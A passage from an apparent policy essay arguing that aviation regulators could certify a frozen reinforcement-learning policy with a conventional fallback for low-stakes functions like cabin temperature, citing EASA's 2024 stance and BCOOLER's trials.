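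This reply is convincing for cars and medical devices, where a developer can use RL today if it has the evidence. It is weaker for aviation, where a developer with good evidence still has no finished standard to follow. The delay makes sense for a policy that flies the aircraft, but much less for one that adjusts the cabin temperature. In 2024, EASA was willing to accept unsupervised learning where a failure would have only minor effects. A frozen RL policy with a conventional controller ready to take over, as in BCOOLER's trials, would be no more dangerous if it controlled only cabin temperature, and assessing it would give inspectors some practice before they have to consider an RL autopilot.
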